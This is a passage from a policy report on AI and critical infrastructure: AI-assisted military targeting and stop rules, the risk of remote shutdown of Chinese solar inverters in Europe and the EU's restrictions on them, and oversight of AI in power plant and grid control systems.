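Automatic checks would also help. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some experts want the system to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to examine. Such a check would probably have flagged the school. But many places are poorly mapped, and reviewers might start to assume that any target without a flag is safe to strike, much as staff reportedly did with Maven.

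An analyst who doubts a target also needs a way to stop the strike. In July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such doubts, and how the target is reviewed afterwards. A strong procedure would suspend the strike until a named officer had answered the objection in writing. It would also have to protect analysts from pressure to keep the number of targets high, because similar pressure in Xinjiang made officials' approval worthless.

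AI companies can set their own limits, but these may not cover the most likely mistakes. Anthropic forbids using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Trump administration called the company a supply chain risk and began replacing Claude in its networks. Neither limit would have prevented the strike on the school, because people approved it.

Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes a mandatory pause after grave civilian harm, followed by an independent audit and a public account. A government at war is unlikely to accept a halt to all its strikes, but it might accept a pause limited to fixed targets with records as old as those for the Minab school. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, so such a pause could have started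 then.

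## Solar inverters in Europe: who can switch off the power

Solar panels produce direct current, but homes and the grid use alternating current, so every solar installation needs an inverter to convert it. Chinese companies supply most of Europe's inverters and can reach them over the internet. Hijacking an inverter would mainly give an intruder operational power, because other people depend on the electricity it supplies, whereas hacking Tehran's traffic cameras gave Israel information about people. The European Commission fears that a foreign state could use inverters to cause blackouts, and in April 2026 it restricted EU funding for projects that use Chinese inverters.

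### Why inverters are online

An inverter also measures the grid's voltage and frequency, adjusts its output and disconnects if either leaves its safe range. It can coordinate the panels with a battery, a heat pump or a car charger. According to the IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), none of the world's nearly 3 terawatts of solar capacity could work without inverters.

Owners like to check their panels' output on a phone, and manufacturers want remote access for maintenance, as with Oslo's buses. A typical home inverter therefore connects through the household's router to the manufacturer's server. When the owner changes a setting in the app, the change reaches the inverter through this server, which also sends updates to the inverter's built-in software. So one company can have remote access to equipment owned by millions of households and firms. Large solar farms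 usually have firewalls and professional operators, but few households would notice an unusual command.

Christoph Podewils, head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC), says in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) that all inverter companies, including European ones, have something like a kill switch. It has legitimate uses, such as reducing output when the grid has more power than it can absorb.

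The concern is that the Chinese government could order Chinese companies to use their remote access to solar inverters. Experts told Reuters that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies. A high-risk supplier is one that a government restricts because a foreign state could direct it or exploit its products.

### How much power could disappear

Estimates of the Chinese share of Europe's solar capacity count different things. ESMC, which represents the Chinese companies' European rivals, estimates that inverters made in China serve over 200 gigawatts (GW). *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (Groothuis, 2025), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, gives over 219 GW for six Chinese companies, including over 115 GW for Huawei. Another figure, 168 GW, covers only two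 companies. It is compatible with the six-company total, since it would leave about 51 GW for the other four.

All of these figures are probably too low by now. Groothuis's come from a report published in April 2025. Europe installs roughly 70 GW of solar panels a year, and Chinese companies supplied over 80 per cent of the inverters shipped there in 2025. If the 219 GW figure is for the end of 2024, the total a year later was probably around 270 GW.

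The power supplied to a grid must match the power its customers use at every moment. If a large power source suddenly stops, the grid's frequency falls and reserves have to replace the lost power within seconds. Continental Europe's grid operators plan for a sudden loss of 3 GW, which is roughly the output of two or three large nuclear reactors and about 1.4 per cent of 219 GW.

Losing slightly more than 3 GW would not black out the continent, because if the reserves run out, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to protect the rest. This may explain why estimates of how much capacity would be dangerous differ. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 GW could cause widespread disruption, while Podewils puts the threshold for major disruption at roughly 10 GW.

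Installed capacity also overstates how much power an attacker could remove at a given moment. Solar panels produce nothing at night and little on a dull winter day. Some inverters are offline or behind firewalls, and a command written for one model may not work on another. The European total may also include countries such as Britain, whose grid does not run in step with the continent's. The table shows how much power would disappear under different assumptions, starting from 219 GW:

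| Share of inverters that obey | Sunny midday (output at 50% of capacity) | Dull winter midday (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 GW | 1.1 GW |
| 20% | 22 GW | 4.4 GW |
| 50% | 55 GW | 11 GW |

An attacker would therefore need either sunny weather or control of a large share of the inverters. On a sunny day, controlling about 3 per cent of them would be enough to exceed the planned loss.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

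The official investigation into the blackout of 28 April 2025 does not support Groothuis's reading of it. He wrote, in support of his warning, that Spain's grid collapsed after a 2.2 GW drop. That would mean anyone who could switch off 1 per cent of the Chinese-made capacity could black out a country.

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes three large losses of generation in south-western Spain. Plants supplying 355 megawatts disconnected at 12:32:57, followed by 727 megawatts 19 seconds later and another 928 a second after that. The losses total 2.01 gigawatts, close to Groothuis's figure. But the plants disconnected because the voltage was too high, so their loss was as much a result of the failure as a cause.

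Power lines tend to raise the voltage when they carry little power, and generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power. When one generator disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and pushed other generators past their limits. Automatic equipment then disconnected customers, which helps when a grid is short of power but could not stop a blackout that began with excess voltage.

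The panel found several contributing factors rather than a single root cause. Renewable plants in Spain did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and conventional plants did not control the voltage effectively. Operators had to manually connect some of the equipment that lowers the voltage, which took too long. The panel did not list a cyberattack among the factors. According to slides by EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, Spain and Portugal had enough reserves for a sudden loss of 2 GW. Without the voltage problem, the grid would probably have survived.

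The blackout gives a different reason to worry about inverters. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. An intruder who could change such settings on many inverters might destabilise a grid without switching anything off, so the number of gigawatts an intruder could switch off is a poor measure of that risk. Solar was supplying 20.1 GW across Spain and Portugal before the failure, about four times as much as wind, so how inverters behaved mattered a great deal.

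### Hidden radios and an attack on Poland

In May 2025 Reuters reported, in an article republished by TechCentral, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices inside some Chinese inverters and batteries. Such a device could let someone bypass an owner's firewall. The story came from two unnamed people, who would not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The US energy department said the equipment "may not have malicious intent". In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, Schneier (2025) called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

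An official advisory later supported part of the story. Slashdot's *US Warns Hidden Radios May Be Embedded In Solar-Powered Highway Infrastructure* quotes a second Reuters report about the advisory, which the US highway agency issued in August 2025. The agency said that undocumented cellular radios had turned up in certain foreign-made inverters and battery systems, but it did not name the country of origin or show that anyone had used the radios. A manufacturer might use the same circuit board in several products and leave the radio unused in some of them.

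DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. The Commission says its assessment drew partly on classified evidence, which outsiders cannot check. Manufacturers already have an ordinary connection to the inverters, which their manuals describe, so there is reason for caution even if the inverters contain no hidden radios.

In Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, the attackers entered the farms' systems through poorly protected remote access and damaged the controllers that connect the farms to grid operators. The operators could no longer monitor or control the farms,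 but these kept generating power. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attack.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heating plant, which serves 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but staff responded quickly and customers kept their heating.

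CERT Polska concluded that the attackers could have interrupted generation at the farms, but the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. In January, however, a Polish minister had said that the country came "very close to a blackout", according to a news report reposted by europe.pub. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group associated with Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different Russian-linked group, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

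The Polish attack is good evidence that a hostile state will sabotage renewable energy sites, but it only weakly supports restricting Chinese inverters. The attackers damaged controllers made by Hitachi and Mikronika, often by logging in with default passwords. Better passwords and a second login step would have done more to stop them than a different brand of inverter.

### What AI adds

Very little of this risk depends on AI. A manufacturer's server can send a shutdown command to a million inverters with the same ordinary software it uses to update them.

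AI could help an attacker with the harder parts by coordinating many devices automatically, choosing the moment when the grid has the least spare capacity and reacting as operators try to recover. It could also reduce the work involved by finding weaknesses and writing malicious code. CERT Polska found that a language model had probably written part of the program that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. That part was meant to save time but ran more slowly than simply overwriting whole files would have. Models have improved a lot since then, so they may now make fewer such mistakes.

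Grid operators also use AI, which could help them notice when thousands of inverters receive an unusual command. Energy companies can match supply to demand by coordinating home batteries and solar panels automatically, but more devices must then accept commands from outside.

### Limiting remote access

Lithuania restricts the connection and leaves the hardware in place. pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* reports that Lithuania banned remote Chinese access to the systems that manage solar, wind and storage facilities. The rules took effect in May 2025 and have applied to existing installations since May 2026, the IEA reports, so some owners must retrofit their equipment.

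Taking remote access away from the manufacturer addresses the danger directly and lets developers keep buying cheap inverters. But someone else then has to monitor the equipment and install updates. An update can also hide malicious code that a local technician would have little chance of finding. An owner who refuses all updates avoids that risk but leaves known security flaws unfixed.

SolarPower Europe, the industry's main association, proposes a similar limit for the whole EU. Its report *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, written by the consultancy DNV, recommends that companies control large groups of small devices only from places as secure as the EU, much as EU law restricts where companies can send personal data. This would cover manufacturers from any country. DNV found that over a dozen Western and non-Western manufacturers each control significantly more than 3 GW,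 according to Energy Global's *New report*. A criminal who broke into a German company's server could therefore also cause serious trouble.

### Withholding EU money

The Commission has chosen to exclude suppliers from high-risk countries, starting with the projects it funds. Its guidance treats China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as high-risk, though only China is a major supplier of inverters. The guidance covers direct EU funding and loans from institutions such as the European Investment Bank.

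Projects already in preparation and connected to the EU grid could keep their Chinese inverters if their backers notified the Commission by 1 May 2026 and submitted the projects for a decision before 1 November. Projects outside the EU with no connection to its grid have until 15 April 2027. The Commission can grant exceptions, for instance if changing supplier would delay a project by more than a year. In September it refused to postpone the November deadline, despite warnings from investors and the industry (Euronews, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026).

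The restriction affects only a small part of the market. Abnett, Twidale and Chestney calculated in *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* that it would affect at least 14 GW of new solar capacity a year. In late November the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the total for 2027 to 2030 at just over 21 GW, or about 5 GW a year, according to Energy Global's *EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast CEE solar and storage installations*.

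Europe's dependence would keep growing even under the higher estimate. If Europe installs 70 GW a year and Chinese companies supply 80 per cent of the inverters, they add 56 GW. Subtracting 14 GW leaves 42 GW of new Chinese-made capacity every year. Ryan Davidson, who co-wrote the DNV report, said in PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026) that China would still have enough installed inverters to cause disruption if it wanted to. He also said that the measure "does very little" for cybersecurity, because it does not address the security controls that all distributed energy equipment needs.

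### Cost, delay and protectionism

Replacing Chinese inverter suppliers would not add much to the price of a large solar farm. The IEA estimates a premium of about $13 per kilowatt on a total cost of $760, or just under 2 per cent. For a 100-megawatt farm, that is $1.3 million on $76 million. The premium can be proportionately larger for small systems. At the IEA's typical price, a 5-kilowatt home system costs about $5,000. A non-Chinese inverter would add $150 to $200 for the simpler type, but about $1,000 for a model that also manages a battery or for very small inverters fitted to individual panels.

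Supply may be a bigger obstacle to a phase-out than price. Europe can make about 95 GW of inverters a year, slightly more than the 90 GW it buys, but its factories don't always make the models customers want. The European Investment Bank and other lenders warned that a strict phase-out would force them to abandon many projects (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU's phase-out of China-made inverters gets a reality check*). Chinese companies also have large service networks in Central and Eastern Europe, where some European rivals have few technicians.

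Forecasts of the slowdown vary widely. According to *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026), Wood Mackenzie expects 3 per cent fewer solar and storage installations across the EU from 2027 to 2030, and at least 5 per cent fewer in Central and Eastern Europe. Jan Krcmar of the Czech Solar Association told Reuters he expects a drop of at least two-thirds over the next one to three years. Wood Mackenzie's figures are more credible because they draw on more than 30 companies and associations, while Krcmar's association has Huawei as a member. European manufacturers, who also have an interest in the outcome, are the most optimistic. Fronius, an Austrian company, said Western producers could meet European demand within a year.

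*EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats* (Pacheco, 2026) reported that the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU denied that Beijing would use energy as a weapon and asked for technological neutrality. Sungrow, the second-largest Chinese manufacturer, told Reuters that it strictly complies with EU rules and builds cybersecurity into its systems. The Commission answered the charge of protectionism by pointing out that Japanese and South Korean companies remain eligible. The United States has gone further. Since July 2026, it has restricted new inverter models from any foreign country unless a security department approves them, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026).

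The security concern may be valid even though European manufacturers will profit from the restriction. A laboratory can test an inverter's current software but not an update that the manufacturer hasn't written yet, so it is reasonable to consider who could give the manufacturer orders. It is fairer to criticize the Commission for not explaining how a Chinese company could get off the list, an omission noted in The Star's *Brussels bans Chinese inverters from EU-funded power projects* (2026). A company with no way to regain access has less reason to accept inspections or give up remote control. According to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026), a September 2026 draft proposed judging individual suppliers instead of whole countries, which might give companies a way to regain access.

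### A wider ban and local gateways

A revised EU Cybersecurity Act could cover inverters that the funding rules do not. The Commission published a draft in January 2026 that would let it require protective measures after assessing the risks and likely impact, according to SolarPower Europe's *European Commission publishes draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act* (2026). PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers* adds that the EU could order owners to remove products already installed.

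The draft sets a 36-month deadline for removing high-risk suppliers from key functions in mobile phone networks. In *Proposed amendments to the CSA2*, ESMC asks for the same treatment of inverters. *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reported that in October an expert group advising the Commission recommended restrictions in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in panels. The draft was still awaiting adoption in late November.

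Quickly replacing all 219 GW of Chinese inverters would cost about $6 billion, excluding installation, at the IEA's average world price of $28 per kilowatt. Non-Chinese models and small units for homes would cost more. Replacement would also use more than two years of Europe's entire inverter production. Inverters often wear out after 10 to 15 years, so a rule that applied only when owners replaced them would be much cheaper, but many Chinese models would stay in use well into the 2030s.

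A local gateway, a device between the inverter and the internet that sends readings out but accepts only a short list of commands, could reduce the risk sooner. It could let the manufacturer look for faults but block any shutdown order the grid operator hadn't approved. Fitting a gateway in every home might cost too much, but an independent server inside the EU could do the same job for many home inverters at once. pv magazine's *SolarPower Europe calls for stronger cybersecurity measures* (2024) describes a similar proposal for a security layer that monitors the commands manufacturers send to large numbers of devices. An independent server could also limit how many inverters switch off in any one minute, giving grid operators time to respond.

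A hidden radio could bypass a gateway, so inspectors would still need to take some inverters apart. The gateway also needs good security. The attackers got into the Polish wind and solar farms through the devices that served as firewalls.

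## AI in the control rooms of power plants and grids

Companies that run power plants and electricity grids use AI to forecast demand and predict faults, and in a few places they let it adjust equipment. These companies install the AI themselves and decide what it can access, so the main danger is that it makes a mistake and nobody corrects it in time. This differs from the risk with Europe's solar inverters, which someone could misuse against their owners' wishes. The harm a mistake can do depends largely on where the AI sits in the control system.

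### The layers of a control system

Engineers often describe an industrial control system with the Purdue model, which arranges the equipment in levels from the machinery up to the office. In a gas-fired power plant, a thermometer in the turbine's exhaust belongs to level 0. A controller at level 1 uses its readings to adjust the fuel many times a second. Operators at level 2 watch the whole turbine on a screen and can change its targets. Computers at level 3 store years of readings from the site, and staff in the business offices above decide how much electricity to sell the next day.

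The guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA published with its partners in December 2025 gives examples of established and potential uses of AI at each level:

| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
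| 2 | Operators' screens and supervisory software | Early warnings of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide records and planning | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse exported data and improve workflows |

An error at the top level usually has to get past several people before it affects a machine, but an error at level 1 can move a valve within milliseconds. The plant's separate safety system is meant to catch such errors.

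### Advice, control within limits and safety functions

The risk depends on what the owner allows the model to do as well as on its level, because a model at level 1 might only raise an alarm. The model may give advice, meaning it makes a prediction or recommendation and a person decides whether to act on it. It may have control within fixed limits, meaning it changes settings itself but separate software rejects any value outside a range engineers have chosen. Or it may have control of a safety function, meaning it decides when to shut equipment down or takes some other action that prevents an accident.

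Most AI systems in the power industry only provide advice. In New York, utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images so that crews know where to cut back trees. National Grid, a large utility, uses a system called GridCARE to find spare capacity for big new customers. None of these systems operates a switch, but a bad prediction could waste money or delay a repair.

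Nuclear plants have also started by using AI to advise staff. In late 2024 the Diablo Canyon plant in California began installing a generative AI system from the start-up Atomic Canyon that helps staff search the plant's technical documents. The system has no connection to the reactor's controls. It could still contribute to an accident if a technician followed its incorrect summary of a procedure, so staff need to check the original document before acting on a summary.

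GE Vernova, a turbine maker, sells software that learns how a gas turbine behaves and continually adjusts its flame temperature and the way it divides fuel between burners. The turbine's ordinary controller still enforces fixed operating limits. Koch's *No Boots on Deck?* describes an oil and gas generation project in the North Sea that is working towards autonomous operation. Koch writes that a "one-button start-up" has come closer to engineering reality. Much of such a start-up may not need a learned model, however, because a fixed program can also open valves in the right order and check the temperature after each step.

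On the grid, the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia uses Tesla's Autobidder software, which forecasts prices and decides when to charge the battery or sell its power. This too is control within limits, because the battery's own electronics prevent it from overheating or exceeding its rated power. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Tools that support operators would give advice, but managing operations could involve control, depending on how much authority the grid's owners give the tools.

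There is no well-documented case of a power plant whose safety system relies on a learned model. Even ordinary control has been slow to adopt AI. Emerson's *From Cloud to Control Layer*, a 2025 blog post, quotes an article that describes AI as struggling to gain adoption in the control layer. Emerson sells control systems and would profit from faster adoption, so this admission is fairly credible. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026) reports that Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, another supplier, was still arguing in November 2026 that AI in power plants depends on trusted control and cybersecurity.

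Advice from an AI model can turn into control without anyone deciding that it should, even if the model is only allowed to give warnings. If a model has correctly warned of every failing pump for three years, staff may stop walking round to listen to the pumps. Nobody would then notice the first fault the model misses.

### What nine agencies recommend

The December 2025 guidance is voluntary and is the most detailed official advice on these problems. Nine agencies wrote it, three from the United States and one each from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Companies such as BP and Cisco contributed.

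CISA and its partners advise owners to ask first whether they need AI, since an established technology may do the job with less complexity. They illustrate this with a fictional company that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. It aims to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, with few false alarms. The only risk they list in the example is that the company might replace parts too early. A missed failure would probably be worse, especially if the company had cut its regular inspections to save money.

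Model drift is hard to notice because the model keeps producing answers with high confidence after the plant has changed. The agencies therefore want owners to record the model's inputs and outputs, set limits for acceptable performance and test updated models in simulation before using them. Operators should also be able to check the AI against something independent, such as another vibration sensor or their own senses. For example, a model trained on a generator's old bearings might report a fault in the new ones, but a technician with a hand on the casing could feel that the generator was running smoothly.

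As with facial recognition, false alarms can outnumber real ones even when the model is accurate. Suppose a plant checks 500 machines once a day, and the model gives a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, or about 180 a year. If ten machines develop faults that year and the model catches nine, 95 per cent of the alarms are false. Operators who notice this will start to ignore the alarms. The agencies therefore tell owners to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults, and not to rely on the error rate alone.

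The agencies recommend that data only flow out of the plant, which means an outside AI can give advice but cannot control equipment. An owner who wants AI to control equipment must therefore run the model inside the plant's own network. Some suppliers now undermine this separation by building AI into devices that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies suggest that owners ask whether such a device can work offline and insist on a contract that lets them turn the AI features off. They also warn that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments, a concern that also led the EU to restrict Chinese inverters.

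Pushing data out protects the plant from outside commands, but the data can still be valuable to an attacker. Network diagrams and safety documents stay useful for years. Pressure and temperature readings normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces for much longer.

Owners should decide in advance when the plant will go back to conventional automation or manual control. For example, a plant could switch off a learned controller whenever its predictions of steam pressure are wrong by more than 2 per cent for a minute. This works only if the old controls are in good order and staff still know how to use them, so the plant should regularly run without the AI. These runs are somewhat less efficient, which gives managers a reason to skip them.

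The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A language model can produce plausible but false answers, and developers usually build some randomness into its output, so the same readings could lead to different decisions. An owner can turn most of this randomness off, but the model may then give the same wrong answer every time. Language models have improved a lot since December 2025 and make fewer such mistakes, but a low average error rate is not enough for a safety system, which has to work on the rare day when everything else has failed.

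### Proving that failures are rare

Engineers might want to show that an AI safety system fails less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). IEC 61508, the basic international standard for such systems, groups them by how often they may fail, and one in 10,000 is the boundary between its two strictest levels.

If the system failed once in 10,000 demands on average, its chance of passing any one trial would be 0.9999, and its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row would be 0.9999 to the power of *n*. Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less often than this need enough trials, all passed, to bring that chance below 5 per cent, which takes 29,956. The rule of three approximates this number by dividing three by the failure rate to be ruled out, which here gives 30,000.

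| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one simulated trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 7 months |

If the system fails once, the engineers need about 47,000 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. If they retrain the model to correct that failure, they have a new system and should start counting again.

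Three weeks of computer time is cheap, but it is hard to make the trials resemble the demands the system will face in real use. A simulator contains only the accidents its designers thought of, and the worst real accidents often involve a combination of events that nobody expected. Thirty thousand variations on a stuck valve would provide little evidence of how the system would handle a stuck valve during a flood with two broken sensors. Real demands would be better evidence, but a well-run plant may have only one a year, so a single plant would need 30,000 years to collect enough.

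Conventional safety systems would face the same problem if testing were the only evidence for them, but their logic can be as simple as closing the fuel valve when the pressure passes 12 bar. An engineer can read that rule, check every case it covers and use records of similar parts to calculate how often the system's parts fail. Nobody can yet read a large neural network this way. CISA and its partners say it is still unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions would be good enough for industrial control. They add that most international technical standards for AI were written with office computing in mind, so a supplier may have no suitable standard to certify its product against.

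### How an independent safety system helps

Owners can avoid most of this burden by letting AI run the process while a conventional safety system guards against its mistakes. Suppose a boiler's owner wants no more than one explosion in 1,000 years. If the AI were the only protection, the rule of three would require 3,000 years of operation without an explosion, or one year at each of 3,000 identical boilers.

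Now suppose a separate safety system shuts off the burner at 12 bar and fails once in 1,000 demands. If the learned controller pushed the pressure past the limit once a year, the boiler would still explode only once in 1,000 years on average. Showing that the controller exceeds the limit less than once a year takes three years at one boiler, or one year at three boilers. The owner needs only modest evidence about the AI because the case for safety depends mostly on equipment that engineers understand well.

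The calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. If they share a pressure gauge and it sticks at 10 bar, the controller keeps adding fuel and the safety system does not stop it. If the AI can change the 12-bar limit, one mistake can make both systems fail. The safety system therefore needs its own sensors and its own way to shut off the fuel, and the AI must be unable to change the safety system's settings. Nuclear engineers applied the same idea to ordinary software long before the current wave of AI. Britain's Sizewell B reactor has a computerised protection system and a second one that uses no software.

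According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC also covers non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls. Factories use a similar arrangement to protect workers from robots.

A power plant that shuts down and disconnects protects its own equipment but can make a disturbance worse for the rest of the grid, as in the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. If hundreds of plants used the same learned controller, an unusual event could cause them all to make mistakes at once. Each plant's safety system might then work correctly while the grid collapsed. Grid operators would need to test how such controllers behave together, and could limit how much capacity depends on any one model.

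### Four modes of oversight

The remaining question is what people should do while the AI is running. Sharma and Pursiainen, two researchers at the Arctic University of Norway, distinguish four modes of oversight and suggest where each one fits:

- Fully automated: the AI acts without routine human involvement, within safety limits set in advance. Their example is balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds.
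- Human on the loop: the AI acts while a person watches and can take over, as in steady operation of a plant.
- Human in the loop: the AI has to wait for approval, as when a grid operator restores service after an outage and a wrong switch could injure someone.
- Human in command: people set the goals, the limits and the point at which the AI must hand a problem to them. The researchers suggest this for crises, when someone has to choose, for example, which districts will lose power.

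One company could use all four modes at once for different tasks and switch between them as conditions change. The paper is an argument based on earlier research and includes no experiment comparing the modes, so it offers a sensible way to divide the work but no measure of how much safer each mode is.

The Iberian blackout supports the case for automating fast decisions, since the three large losses of generation all happened within 20 seconds, too fast for anyone to study a recommendation and approve it. But such automation doesn't have to use AI. Protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty lines, have reacted in fractions of a second for decades by following fixed rules. Justifying a learned model requires evidence that it does better than a simple rule at the same speed.

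The human on the loop is probably the weakest of the four, because people are bad at watching for events that rarely happen. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the hardest ones, while depriving them of the practice they need. A control room staffed around the clock needs about five crews. If operators have to take over from the AI once every five years, each crew will do so about once in 25 years. Many operators will therefore do it for the first time in a real emergency, after years of watching a screen on which nothing went wrong.

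Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge much of this. They note that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis, and that a constant stream of alerts can overload operators. They recommend training in simulators and software that shows only the most relevant information. Simulators help a lot with emergencies that someone has foreseen, as airline pilots' training shows. But filtering carries a risk, because the AI selects what to show and may hide the one reading that would have revealed its own mistake.

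Limits set in advance on what an AI can do are more reliable than an operator intervening at the last minute. An engineer who decides that an AI may never change a turbine's output by more than 5 per cent in a minute has time to think and colleagues who can object. The limit then works whether or not the operator is alert. It also slows a failure down, which gives the operator a better chance of stopping it.

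### The EU's rules for safety components

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act doesn't ban fully automated control, but suppliers must meet the usual requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight, monitor the systems after sale, and report serious incidents. Where appropriate, they must also build in limits that the AI cannot override.

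An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from the following week to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The article gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into products already subject to EU safety laws. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, also gives the December date for stand-alone systems. The amendment itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance.

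The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or better performance don't count. A learned controller intended only to save fuel would fall outside the high-risk rules, even if its mistakes could push a boiler past its pressure limit. That is reasonable where an independent safety system backs up the controller, but the definition doesn't require one. The supplier also determines the intended purpose, which gives it an incentive to describe a product as an efficiency tool.

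The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of which AI systems it would classify as high-risk. These include water-pressure sensors that use AI, software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic, and AI-equipped cameras that protect a power facility's perimeter. Forecasts of electricity demand would not be high-risk, nor would robots that patrol a heating plant and only report what they detect. The Commission also excludes software that forecasts imbalances on the grid because the link to any harm is indirect, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

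Two of the examples are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data counts as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. Much of the software in a control room would fit both descriptions.

In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the result a "narrow gateway" to high-risk status. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. For now, the strictest duties seem likely to cover mainly safety functions, which power companies have hardly begun to hand to AI. Most AI that gives advice and much of the AI that controls equipment within set limits will fall outside those duties.

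### Nuclear guidance and New York's audit

Nuclear regulators can already refuse a design they consider unsafe, so they can restrict AI without a new law. In 2024 the regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles for AI in nuclear plants. These advise developers to consider how much harm a failure could cause and how much autonomy the system has, and to keep following established safety engineering. In its 2023 plan, the American regulator describes a scale from AI that gives people insights to machines that decide with no human involved, and expects closer scrutiny as autonomy increases. Neither document sets a failure rate that an AI system must meet. A company that wanted AI to shut down a reactor would have to persuade the regulator with its own evidence, and would face the problem of the 30,000 trials.

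On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, Utility Dive reported. The companies must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commission warned that AI systems are susceptible to hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", meaning that they can fail abruptly in unfamiliar conditions. It also cited the risk of a "growing dependency", according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

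New York utilities will have to report on their AI systems twice a year and state whether each one uses generative AI or older machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Rory Christian, who chairs the state's Public Service Commission, said that AI had already benefited New Yorkers but that any new tool brings risks. National Grid said it would provide an inventory of its AI systems.

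A regulator can inspect only the software it knows about, so an inventory helps, although it doesn't make any system safer by itself. The order defines AI broadly enough to include a simple demand forecast, so the lists could be long and full of harmless entries. The type of model is also a poor guide to the danger, since a small conventional model that moves a valve can do more damage than a chatbot that answers questions about bills. The commission could sort the entries better by also asking what each system can change without a person's approval and what protects the public if the system is wrong.

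## Robots and automated factories

A general-purpose robot has to work out its own movements from camera images, sometimes with people close by, whereas the AI in a power plant adjusts fixed valves and burners. The robot also records the places it works in, so anyone who can access it remotely may be able to learn about those places and control what the robot does there. Most evidence about these robots still comes from trials and simulations, but some of the same questions already apply to older factory and farm machines.

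### From a picture to a movement

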